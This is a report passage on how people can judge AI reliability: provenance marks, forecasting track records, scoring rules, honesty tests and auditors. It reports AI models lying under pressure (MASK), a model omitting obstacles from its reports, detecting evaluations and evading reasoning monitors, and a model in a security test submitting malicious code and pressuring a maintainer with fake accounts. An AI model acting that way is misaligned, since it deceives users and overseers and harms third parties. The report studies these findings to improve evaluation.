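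All of these attestations are correct, but the answer is wrong and could injure her. The first three show only where the answer came from. The audit gives her some reason to believe it, but a model with that score still gets one question in 20 wrong, and as far as she knows, this may be one of them.

A reader might easily take a "verified" badge on medical advice to mean that someone had checked the advice. Young and colleagues report general confusion about what such methods are for and where they fail. A more careful label would name the company and model without the word "verified".

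Knowing an answer's origin is still valuable, because people can't assess a system's track record unless they know which answers are its own. Forged screenshots can get an honest system blamed for errors it never made. A dishonest company can also dismiss a genuine screenshot of an error as a forgery. If a user has the signed answer, the company can't plausibly deny having issued it, unless someone stole its key. The signed answer would also help the user claim on a bond that the company had promised to pay for errors.

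Attesting to the model also lets users detect when it changes. The lawyer who trusted an AI tool's summaries because of their layout would not have noticed if the company had switched to a worse model. If each summary came with an attested hash of the model, his software could warn him of the change, and he would know that the tool's past performance might no longer be a good guide.

### Lost credentials, stolen keys and small edits

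Credentials are often easy to remove. For example, a screenshot of a picture doesn't include its C2PA manifest. Young and colleagues suggest combining manifests with watermarks, so that software can read an identifying number from the picture and use it to look up the lost manifest in a database.

The report examines 60 combinations of results that such checks could give for media generated and signed online. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of these required a manifest whose hash matched the file. A watermark can survive changes to the picture, so a watermark alone can't show that the picture is unaltered. The report recommends that checking tools generally show the public only high-confidence results. It also predicts that skilled attackers, such as governments, could defeat manifests, watermarks and other identification methods even when companies use the best versions of each.

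Stolen keys let someone sign falsehoods in another's name. In one of the report's scenarios, an attacker removes the credentials from an AI-generated picture, adds a statement that it came from a camera, and signs it with a certificate stolen from someone's device. Checking tools can reject the picture only if someone has discovered and reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date. Keys are safer in a well-run data centre than on a phone or camera, which the attacker may own.

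Attackers can also make genuine content look fake without breaking any cryptography. Suppose a photograph shows police beating a protester. Someone who wants to discredit it uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to the sky, and the tool accurately records that AI edited the picture. If a social media site then displays only "Made or edited with AI", many people will dismiss the photograph. Young and colleagues recommend showing which part changed and, if possible, the original picture, so viewers can see that the edit didn't matter.

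The same could happen with text. Claude's watermark may appear in writing that Claude only proofread, so someone could have Claude proofread a whistleblower's statement and then present the watermark as evidence that AI had invented the statement.

### What EU law has required since August 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, it has four main requirements:

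- Providers must design AI systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect that AI generated or manipulated it.
- Organisations that use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has had human review or editorial control.
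- Organisations must tell people when they use AI to recognise their emotions or sort them into categories by their biometric data.

The marking requirement doesn't cover computer code or standard editing such as correcting spelling. Companies that break the rules can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

An amending law postponed some other deadlines in the AI Act but left Article 50's start date unchanged, according to the law firm Cobalt. The only part deferred was the marking requirement for systems already on the market before 2 August, which providers had until 2 December 2026 to meet. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period ended on schedule.

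Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. According to a summary by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, the code asks providers to use both digitally signed records and watermarks, and to offer the public a free way to detect their marks. At present, someone who finds a suspicious picture may have to try each company's detector in turn. The code gives providers until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. IPTC also points out that no current technique meets all four of the Act's criteria for marks, which are effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability.

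According to the Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, one aim of the rules is to help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". The rules can help someone who would otherwise mistake a deepfake for a real video. They do much less for someone choosing between two chatbots, since she already knows that both are AI and both must mark what they write. The code encourages but does not require companies to add more detail about a file's origin, which could help distinguish one system from another.

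### When people trust whatever has no mark

Marking some items can change what people think of the rest. In the *implied truth effect*, warnings on some items make people more inclined to believe the items without warnings. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which this happened even after participants had learned how the labelling worked.

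That research concerned warnings about credibility. An AI mark doesn't indicate whether a claim is true, so it may have a weaker effect on how readers judge unmarked items. But readers who consider AI unreliable may still treat the mark as a warning and assume that a person wrote everything unmarked.

This could hurt honest systems, because the developers of dishonest ones have more reason to avoid marks. Suppose a health forum contains 100 AI-written posts, half from honest systems and half from dishonest ones. All 50 honest posts keep their marks, but the people behind the dishonest posts remove the marks from 40 of theirs:

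| AI-written posts | Honest system | Dishonest system |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | 50 | 10 |
| Unmarked | 0 | 40 |

Honest systems produced 83 percent of the marked posts, so a reader who treats the mark as a warning will mostly doubt honest systems. The 40 unmarked posts, meanwhile, look as if people wrote them.

People can't easily correct for missing or false labels by looking at the content. Mitrevska and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 30 people who looked at real and AI-generated faces with correct labels, false labels or none. Responses to real and AI-generated faces didn't clearly differ, but labels changed the responses. False labels produced a stronger signal linked to re-evaluating an image, so people may have registered some of the mismatches. The sample was small, and the responses don't show whether anyone would have rejected a false label.

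Mitrevska and colleagues see a case for labelling human work as well, which would make a missing label less reassuring. But Young and colleagues warn that once authentic media usually carry credentials, people may start to doubt anything without them. People would then be less likely to believe someone who films an atrocity on an old phone that can't add credentials.

A mark that named the company and the model would be more useful to the honest systems on the health forum than one that only showed that AI was used, because readers could look up how often that model had been right in the past.

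## Track records and how to score them

Someone who knows which model wrote an answer can look up that model's track record, if anyone has kept one. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested human experts this way, collecting their economic and political predictions from the 1980s onwards and waiting to see which came true. Despite their reputations, the experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later described a small group of skilled forecasters, the "superforecasters".

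### What makes a record evidence

A *track record* is a public history of a source's checkable statements and how they turned out. It is good evidence only if it meets four conditions:

- The source commits to each claim before anyone knows the answer, in words precise enough to be wrong. "Tensions may rise" will never count as an error.
- Someone other than the source or its developer judges the outcomes.
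- The record includes every claim, or a random sample of them.
- The same system made all the claims.

Selective reporting is the easiest way to fake a record. Suppose a developer enters 100 bots in a contest with ten yes-or-no questions, and every bot guesses at random. There is a 66 percent chance that at least one bot gets nine or more right. If the developer publishes only that bot's results, the bot will look highly skilled, even though every forecast was fixed in advance and judged fairly.

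Attestation helps with the last condition because it can show that the model answering today is the one the record describes. Without attestation, a seller could also drop a name with a bad record and start again under a new one.

Even a record that meets all four conditions needs something to compare it with. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Samaya's AI beat analysts' earnings estimates 40 times out of 50. If each comparison had been a coin flip, a result at least that good would happen in about one of every 84,000 sets of 50, so luck is a poor explanation.

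Beating the analysts may be easier than it sounds, because companies often steer them towards figures the company can exceed. If 75 percent of companies exceeded their estimates, someone who knew nothing about the companies and just added a cent to each estimate could beat the analysts about 37 times out of 50, and would do so 40 or more times in about one test out of four. To show skill, the AI has to beat both the analysts and this simple rule.

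### Scoring stated probabilities

Counting correct answers doesn't work well when a system gives probabilities, as it often should. A forecaster who gave rain a 70 percent chance was not wrong just because the day stayed dry.

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often its claims prove true. To measure it, an evaluator gathers all the claims the system made with 80 percent confidence, checks whether about 80 percent of them were true, and repeats this for other confidence levels.

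The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, turns a record into one number. For each claim, the evaluator takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim was true, 0 if it was false) and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

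Suppose two systems are each right about 80 percent of their claims. One always states 80 percent confidence and the other always states 99 percent:

- 80 percent: 0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16
- 99 percent: 0.8 × (1 − 0.99)² + 0.2 × 0.99² ≈ 0.196

They are equally accurate, but the overconfident system has the worse score. This is no accident of the numbers. If a claim has a probability q of being true and the system states p, its expected score is

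q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The system can't change q(1 − q), which depends only on how uncertain the claim is, but it can make (p − q)² zero by stating the probability it believes. Any other answer makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

Some natural-looking scoring rules reward exaggeration. If the evaluator averaged the differences between forecasts and outcomes without squaring them, a system that said 80 percent and was right 80 percent of the time would score 0.32, but one that claimed certainty in the same answers would get a better score, 0.20. Training a model on that rule would teach it to overstate its confidence.

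Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In a city where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. An equally well-calibrated colleague who says 90 percent on a quarter of the days and 10 percent on the rest scores 0.09.

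Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Harford contrasts asking whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month with asking whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. Anyone can score close to zero on the Scottish question, so two systems' scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions or someone has adjusted for difficulty.

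### How many answers to check

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen answers from a chatbot and finds no errors. If 1 percent of the chatbot's answers were wrong, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The auditor can conclude that the error rate is probably below 1 percent, but not that it is zero. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day could pass this check and still give thousands of wrong answers.

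As a rule of thumb, n checks without an error show with about 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 3/n:

| Random checks, all correct | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Comparing two good systems takes even more work. If one is wrong 2 percent of the time and the other 3 percent, an auditor would need to check about 3,800 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Few users will check that many, so a developer who cuts a system's error rate from 3 to 2 percent can't expect users to notice.

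The rule assumes that the answers are a random sample and that their errors are independent. If the developer picks the 300 questions, they may be ones its system usually gets right. If the sample consists of ten questions about drugs, each in 30 versions, one misconception could cause 30 errors, and the sample provides little more evidence than ten questions would.

### The forecasting record in 2026

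The best public records of AI judgment come from forecasting contests. Nobody knows the answers when the contest opens, so a model can't have memorised them, and the organisers decide who was right.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest each season called the Metaculus Cup, with new questions every week. A typical season has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. That summer, an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

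On 20 August, with the summer contest still running, the leading bot was narrowly ahead of the best human, by 661 points to 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with Preseen but still calls such results more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. Each season has so few questions and so many entrants that the winner probably benefited from luck as well as skill.

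Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a more controlled comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In the spring round, the organisers chose the bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer, so bots that got lucky on those questions gained no advantage in the comparison. They also hid the professionals' forecasts so that no bot could copy them.

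Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the Pros' lead over the bots in each round:

| Round | Pros' lead, points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

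The points come from the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave the right answer to a yes-or-no question 60 percent, a 20-point lead means the Pros gave it about 73 percent, and a 0.26-point lead means they gave it 60.2 percent. If the two teams were equally good, there would be about a 94 percent chance of a gap at least as large as this summer's.

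Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the Pros, so anyone who judged AI forecasters by the whole field would have badly underrated the best ten bots. Here, a public record of each bot's scores removes much of that problem.

ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. On its accuracy index, someone who always answers 50 percent scores 50, and someone who is always certain and right scores 100. Harford reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. Someone who gave a 68.9 percent chance to events that all then happened would score 68.9, which is equivalent to a Brier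 score of about 0.097.

ForecastBench compares AI systems' answers to new questions with superforecasters' answers to questions from 2024. It adjusts for difficulty, but its organisers admit that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. They hedged the title of their July announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

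Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that language models match superforecasters. It reports that the models have not matched the firm's own forecasters in a small sample of client work, though the firm sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. It also argues that an AI that follows market prices will follow them even when the market overreacts to news. An AI that copied a good market's prices could earn a good record, but that record would be a poor guide to how it would do on questions with no market.

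### From one kind of question to another

Lange's first reason for not deferring to an AI system was that no one had validated it in the field the question belongs to. Forecasting shows how narrow such a field can be. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander accepts that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and asks how far this success extends to other kinds of questions.

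Forecasting questions can be ordinary, such as whether a party will win the next election, or *conditional*, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if that party won. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, but would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person.

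Policymakers usually want answers to causal questions, which are even harder. A party may win because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory doesn't show that the victory did any harm, and nobody can rerun the election to find out. The institute is therefore testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

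Good forecasters, both human and AI, have been poor at predicting AI progress itself. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of them, was proved in November. This one miss is weak evidence against the forecasters, since events given a 5 percent chance should happen one time in 20. But Alexander points to a long list of similar failures, all cases where forecasters expected too little progress. These failures may not be independent, because a single surprise about how fast AI improves can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once.

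So the woman with the statin should learn very little from a chatbot's success at forecasting elections. A record on drug interactions would be far more useful to her, especially if it covered patients who take as many medicines as she does.

Some claims take decades to check, and people may never agree on others, such as claims about who was most to blame for a war. Forecasting contests have to use questions that resolve within months, and Good Judgment notes that this limits what anyone can conclude from them.

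Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests a way to score long-range forecasts without waiting years for the outcomes. Developers could train a capable model only on old data and ask it about events that have since happened. For example, a model trained only on data up to 2000 could make 20-year forecasts that researchers could score immediately. They would have to be sure that the training data contained no later information, and success at predicting 2020 from 2000 might not carry over to predicting 2046.

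Evaluators can also check forecasts for contradictions before the outcomes are known. If a system gives a sea wall a 30 percent chance of failing by 2050 and a 20 percent chance of failing by 2060, at least one figure must be wrong. Passing this test is only weak evidence of accuracy, because forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

**New versions.** A track record applies only to the model version that produced it. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, which was probably true then but out of date within a year. New versions usually improve on average, but they can get worse at particular things. In November 2026, when OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, it reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor. In two tests, however, they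 more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

When a new version of an AI system replaces an old one, an auditor can reasonably count the old version's record but give it less weight. Suppose the old version made 20 errors in 1,000 checked answers, and the new one has made 3 in 50. Adding the two records together gives an error rate of 2.2 percent, which mostly reflects the old version. If the auditor counts the 1,000 old checks as only 50, the estimate is 4 percent. How much the old record should count depends on how much the developer changed, which outsiders seldom know.

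Frequent updates make it hard for any version of an AI model to build a long track record. By the time a forecast about 2030 comes true or fails, the developer will probably have retired the model that made it.

### Whether a system says what it believes

A record of accuracy can't show whether a system is honest, since even the drug company's assistant would have an excellent one.

The best-known test of whether a model says what it believes is *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It compares what a model says under pressure with what it appears to believe:

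1. The evaluators ask the model a factual question in several neutral ways. If its answers agree, they treat the shared answer as its belief.
2. They put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. In one example, it works in public relations for the Fyre Festival, a notorious failed music festival, and has to answer a question about whether customers were cheated.
3. They compare the model's answer in that situation with its belief. A contradiction counts as a lie, while an evasive answer does not.
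4. Separately, they compare the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

A model can therefore score well on accuracy and badly on honesty. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and found that many lied under pressure between 20 and 60 percent of the time. Larger models tended to be more accurate but no more honest. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these percentages are not a guide to current systems. The finding still matters because a developer can improve a system's scores on knowledge tests without making it less likely to deceive.

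Companies do give chatbots roles such as public relations officer, and a customer who gets a misleading answer from one is just as misled whether the idea came from the model or from the company's instructions. If the model was only following instructions, that affects who deserves the blame.

A more serious weakness is that the test works only if the neutral answers are sincere. If a model told the same lie in every setting, the evaluators would record it as a mistaken belief. The test also misses paltering, since a true but misleading statement doesn't contradict the model's beliefs.

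Two of Forethought's proposals would be better at catching the drug company's assistant. One is to test people's knowledge of a subject after they have talked to an AI about related topics. If they do worse than people who haven't, the AI may be misleading them, even if every sentence it wrote was true. The other, from *Design Sketches* (2025), is a *flip test*, which swaps the names in otherwise identical cases. An evaluator could give the assistant the results of two drug trials, then swap the pills' names and ask again. If it recommends its owner's pill both times, it is biased, and the evaluator doesn't need to know which pill is better.

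### When models recognise a test

All such tests rely on a model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Suppose a model lies in 20 percent of tempting situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60 percent of tests, evaluators will measure a lying rate of 8 percent. If its successor recognises 90 percent of tests and is otherwise identical, they will measure 2 percent. The developer could announce that lying had fallen by three quarters, even though both models lie to users equally often.

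This is a practical concern with current models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports the company's safety tests, describes more signs than before that the model detected it was being evaluated, according to extracts that Zvi Mowshowitz published in November 2026. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make its good results on other tests less reassuring, though neither shows that it behaves worse in ordinary use.

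Recognising that it is in a forecasting contest does little to raise a model's score, because the model still can't look up who will win next month's election. Recognition matters most in tests of conduct, where the model can easily work out which behaviour the evaluators want.

Evaluators can make their tests look more like real work, or check a random sample of the answers a system has already given real users. Sampling real answers is harder to game, but someone has to protect the users' privacy, and the developer has to let outsiders draw the sample.

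Asking a model how it would behave is no substitute for watching what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests advanced AI, describes an example in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a cybersecurity test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports that no harm resulted.

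When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a questionnaire about its values would have given a much better impression than its conduct did.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising the scenario. The original test ran with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so it can't show how often anything similar would happen in normal use.

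### Tracking reliability automatically

Records are useful only if someone compiles them, and few people have time to check thousands of statements. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes in *Design Sketches* that AI could do most of this work. Its *reliability tracking* tool would sit in a web browser and show how reliable a public figure or organisation had been on a given topic. The tool would

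1. collect the source's past public statements;
2. take a dated sample and sort it into factual claims, predictions and promises;
3. compare the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with what happened, and the promises with what the source did;
4. combine the results into a rating for each type of claim, which users could open to see how the tool reached it.

Forethought estimates that assessing one source would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on how many claims the tool checked and how thoroughly. Hundreds of dollars may be too much for one reader, but it is little for a rating that thousands of people use.

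Some statements are too vague to score directly, so Forethought suggests averaging the scores of their plausible meanings. On controversial subjects, users could choose which sources to treat as reliable, though two people who chose differently might see opposite ratings of the same politician. A source could protect its rating by saying only obvious things or deleting its failed predictions. Forethought therefore suggests tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones.

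The sketch is meant for scoring pundits, politicians and chief executives. Most of what a chatbot says is in private conversations, so there is no public archive to sample. Chatbots are easier to test, though, because an evaluator can put the same thousand questions to all of them on the same day. Forethought proposes regular public tests of AI systems for calibration, flattery, bias towards the developer and similar traits. It also recommends changing the tests from time to time so that developers can't train for one fixed exam.

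Errors by the AI that does the scoring would shrink the measured differences between good and bad systems. Suppose it marks 5 percent of correct claims as wrong and 5 percent of wrong claims as correct. A system that is wrong 2 percent of the time would then appear to be wrong 6.8 percent of the time, and one that is wrong 10 percent of the time would appear to be wrong 14 percent. The second system makes five times as many errors as the first, but would appear to make only about twice as many. Evaluators could have people recheck a random sample of the verdicts to measure this effect, then correct the ratings for it.

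Forethought expects the social problems to be harder than the technical ones. Sources with poor ratings will call the tool unreliable, may build rival tools that rate them more favorably, and may sue. Forethought proposes publishing the method, and perhaps every verdict, so that anyone who doubts a rating can check the claims behind it.

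## Incentives to keep or exploit a reputation, and who vouches for it

Suppose the drug company's assistant answers questions about blood pressure fairly for three years, including questions about cheaper generics, and independent testers confirm this. Then a trial suggests that the company's best-selling pill damages the kidneys, and a patient asks the assistant whether the pill is safe. The assistant has a record of thousands of fair answers, but the company had less to gain from slanting any of those than it has from slanting this one.

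That record fits an honest system. It also fits a developer that has been saving its credibility for the day it needs it.

### When a lie becomes worth telling

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who has to decide whether to trust an adviser without knowing the adviser's motives. Advisers become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so even a hostile adviser, who wants the listener to get things wrong, has a reason to tell the truth for a while. The hostile adviser lies once the gain from lying is large enough, which Sobel describes as cashing in on a reputation.

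Suppose being believed is worth 1 per period to the adviser, who values each period at 0.9 times the one before. A lie brings an extra gain now, but everyone finds out and nobody believes the adviser again. The adviser gives up

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

So an adviser benefits from lying only when the lie gains more than 9. If lies would gain only 2 or 3 for years, the adviser would build a spotless record, then lie on the first question where a lie would gain 10.

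The threshold falls quickly if the adviser may not be around to enjoy the reputation:

| Chance that the reputation still matters next period | Gain above which a lie pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9 |
| 90% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 0.8 |
| 0% | 0 |

Developers replace AI models often, which can shorten the time over which a model's reputation matters to them. If people attach trust only to a model version, a developer loses little by slanting the answers of a version it will retire next month. A record of dishonesty should therefore follow the company, even though a record of accuracy applies only to one version. Otherwise, each release will give the company a clean start.

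A change of owner can have a similar effect. An honest owner would value the reputation in this example at 10, including the current period. A buyer who planned one lie worth 30 could outbid every honest buyer, and users might not notice that the company had a new owner.

Sometimes the horizon stays the same but the stakes rise sharply, as they did with the kidney trial. An election or a bank run could raise them for a general chatbot. So it makes sense to ask what a source would gain from this particular statement if it were false. The woman with the statin had little reason to suspect a motive behind her chatbot's warning. If the antibiotic's manufacturer had run the chatbot and it had told her the combination was safe, she should have been more suspicious, even if its record was just as good.

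The threshold of 9 also holds only if every lie is discovered. If the chance of discovery is only 50 percent, a lie is worth telling once the gain from it exceeds 4.5.

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is unreliable, such as people who give tips about share prices. Because honest advisers are sometimes wrong too, the public can't be sure that a false tip was a lie, and an opportunist can mislead people repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

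Suppose users are 90 percent confident that a system is honest. They expect an honest system to be wrong 5 percent of the time and a dishonest one 25 percent. After one false statement, they should be 64 percent confident. Seven correct statements in a row bring their confidence back to 90 percent. A system that lied less often than users expected of a dishonest one could keep lying occasionally and regaining their trust for a long time.

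An excellent reputation can make lying attractive. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) describes a health agency that wants people to take precautions every week, while people want to take them only when the risk of infection is high. The public does not know whether the agency is committed to a fixed and fairly truthful policy or is a strategic agency imitating one that is. In the equilibrium that is best for the strategic agency, it lies whenever its reputation is very high, and people still follow its advice.

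It is reasonable for people to believe the agency's warnings. Suppose the risk is high in 40 percent of weeks and there is a 95 percent chance that the agency always tells the truth. Even if an agency that doesn't always tell the truth would issue a warning every week, a warning has a 93 percent chance of being right.

Mathevet and colleagues also found in their computations that, with rare exceptions, the strategic agency was less likely to tell the truth the better its reputation was. A good record still raises the chance that a source is honest, but a dishonest source with a good record can do more damage than a dishonest source without one.

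### Honest advisers who shade the truth

Concern for their reputation can also lead honest advisers to give advice they don't believe. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. She isn't racist, but a racist would give the same advice, so a policymaker who hears it will think she is more likely to be racist. He will then discount what she tells him about other policies. If she cares enough about those policies, she will recommend affirmative action against her own judgment.

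In Morris's model, the good adviser wants exactly what the decision-maker wants and values her reputation only because it makes her future advice useful. The bad adviser always pushes the decision-maker in one direction.

Suppose users think there is an 80 percent chance that a chatbot is impartial and a 20 percent chance that it always favours the left. They ask whether a city's higher minimum wage cost jobs. "No" is the answer the left would like. An impartial chatbot reports what its evidence indicates, which is right 90 percent of the time, while a slanted one always says no. Once the truth is known, users should revise their opinion of the chatbot as follows:

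| Chatbot's answer | Was it right? | Chance that the chatbot is impartial |
|---|---|---|
| No (sounds left-wing) | Yes | 78% |
| No (sounds left-wing) | No | 29% |
| Yes (sounds right-wing) | Yes | 100% |
| Yes (sounds right-wing) | No | 100% |

The impartial chatbot loses credibility by giving a correct answer that sounds left-wing, and gains it by giving a wrong one that sounds right-wing. This also affects how much users trust its next answer. If the chatbot gives another left-wing-sounding answer to a similar question, users who started undecided should be 76 percent confident in that answer. They would be 90 percent confident in it if the chatbot's first answer had sounded right-wing.

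Users who understand that an impartial chatbot may give right-sounding answers for show will stop learning much from those answers. Morris proves that if the good adviser cares enough about her reputation, she conveys no information. A stronger wish to stand out usually helps honest sources distinguish themselves when the signal is hard to fake, but here dishonest sources can say the same things just as easily.

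A developer would more likely soften the answer than reverse it. It might train the chatbot to say "studies disagree" whenever the evidence favours one party. If the studies mostly agree, that statement is false, and a system that makes it knowingly is no longer honest in this report's sense. Misusing the phrase also makes it less credible when studies do disagree.

Softer wording does no harm if readers can still tell what the finding is. Morris calls this the innocuous version, in which speakers change their words but listeners work out what they mean. A chatbot could avoid both parties' slogans and still report that the wage rise led to few job losses, with the estimates and their margins of error.

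Users still have reason to heed signs of slant. Morris points out that worry about reputation also makes bad advisers less biased, and that listeners learn from early advice whom to believe later. Either benefit can outweigh the loss of honest advice. Bluntness doesn't prove honesty, either. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that unbiased experts may sometimes take an offensive position because it helps their reputation, and a chatbot whose makers advertise it as fearless also has a reputation to maintain.

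### What makes an auditor independent

Since a record can mislead in both of these ways, listeners may want someone else to vouch for a system. Auditors examine the system, certifiers decide whether it qualifies for a certification mark, and standards bodies write the criteria. One organisation may do more than one of these jobs.

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Its founding idea, as Fortune (2026) sums it up, is that AI companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines frontier AI auditing as a job for outsiders, who check whether what a developer says about safety and security is true and whether its systems and working methods meet the standards that apply to them. That definition doesn't directly cover whether a chatbot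 slants its answers, but auditors could use many of the same methods to check.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a long paper that accompanied the launch, sets out what independence requires. Financial auditing and European aviation certification already have independence rules, and so does AEF-1, the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. The paper warns that such rules are not enough if an auditor believes that future work, or continued access to the company, depends on a favourable result. It recommends

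- public registers of conflicts of interest;
- cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit;
- limits on selling other services to those companies;
- disclosure of financial and advisory ties.

Sobel's arithmetic implies that an auditor with more clients has more reason to be strict. Suppose an auditor earns 1 a year from each client and values the future as before. If it fails a client's system, it loses that client and 9 in future fees. If it passes a bad system, there is a 20 percent chance that someone exposes the false pass and every client leaves. With three clients, the auditor would lose 0.2 × 27 = 5.4 on average by passing the bad system, which is less than 9, so it earns more by passing it. With 20 clients, the expected loss is 0.2 × 180 = 36, so it earns more by failing the system.

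The break-even point is five clients. Few companies build the most advanced AI, so an auditor that specialises in them could easily have fewer than five. If someone other than the audited company chose and paid the auditor, most of this pressure would be removed.

Brundage also argues for auditing whole organisations, and Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this shift in focus from individual models to the companies that build them on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. This would help when models are replaced, because a company's way of choosing instructions and handling sponsors may outlast any of its models. But an audit of the company can't show how accurate next month's model will be on drug interactions.

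### Who checks the checker

Auditors need oversight, and so do their overseers. Each step that a listener has to take on trust lowers the confidence she should have in the whole process. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that a regulator approves only sound auditors, 90 percent sure that a sound auditor would choose a good test, and 90 percent sure that a system that passes a good test deserves belief. If all three have to hold, she should be only about 73 percent sure that the process works.

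Separate checkers who examine the same system do much better than a chain, as long as they make different mistakes. They are more likely to do so if they have different funders and, on political questions, different political views.

An AI that checks other AI output also needs to be checked. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an essay on using automated research to build tools that help people find out what is true, raises the question of how to ensure that subtle errors in the first AI judges shrink over time instead of compounding. Events eventually correct the judges on questions such as election forecasts, but nothing corrects them on questions such as what makes a concept clear, where they may end up rewarding whatever people find satisfying.

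Some people can avoid the regress by checking for themselves. An organisation with its own AI developers could repeat a company's main experiments, or even an entire training run, as Finnveden points out in *Project ideas*, a list of proposals for improving how people use AI to form beliefs. People without technical knowledge have to rely on track records or on endorsements from people and institutions they trust. Finnveden therefore suggests working out what government auditors, opposition parties and foreign allies would each need to verify a developer's claims. For example, an opposition party's endorsement could reassure voters who wouldn't believe the government's.

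One official certifier might not be enough to reassure Americans of both parties. According to AP-NORC, the share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 percent. A federal certificate for chatbots would have reassured mainly Democrats in 2024 and slightly more Republicans than Democrats in 2026, even if the certifier had used the same test.

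### Do people trust AI fact-checkers along party lines?

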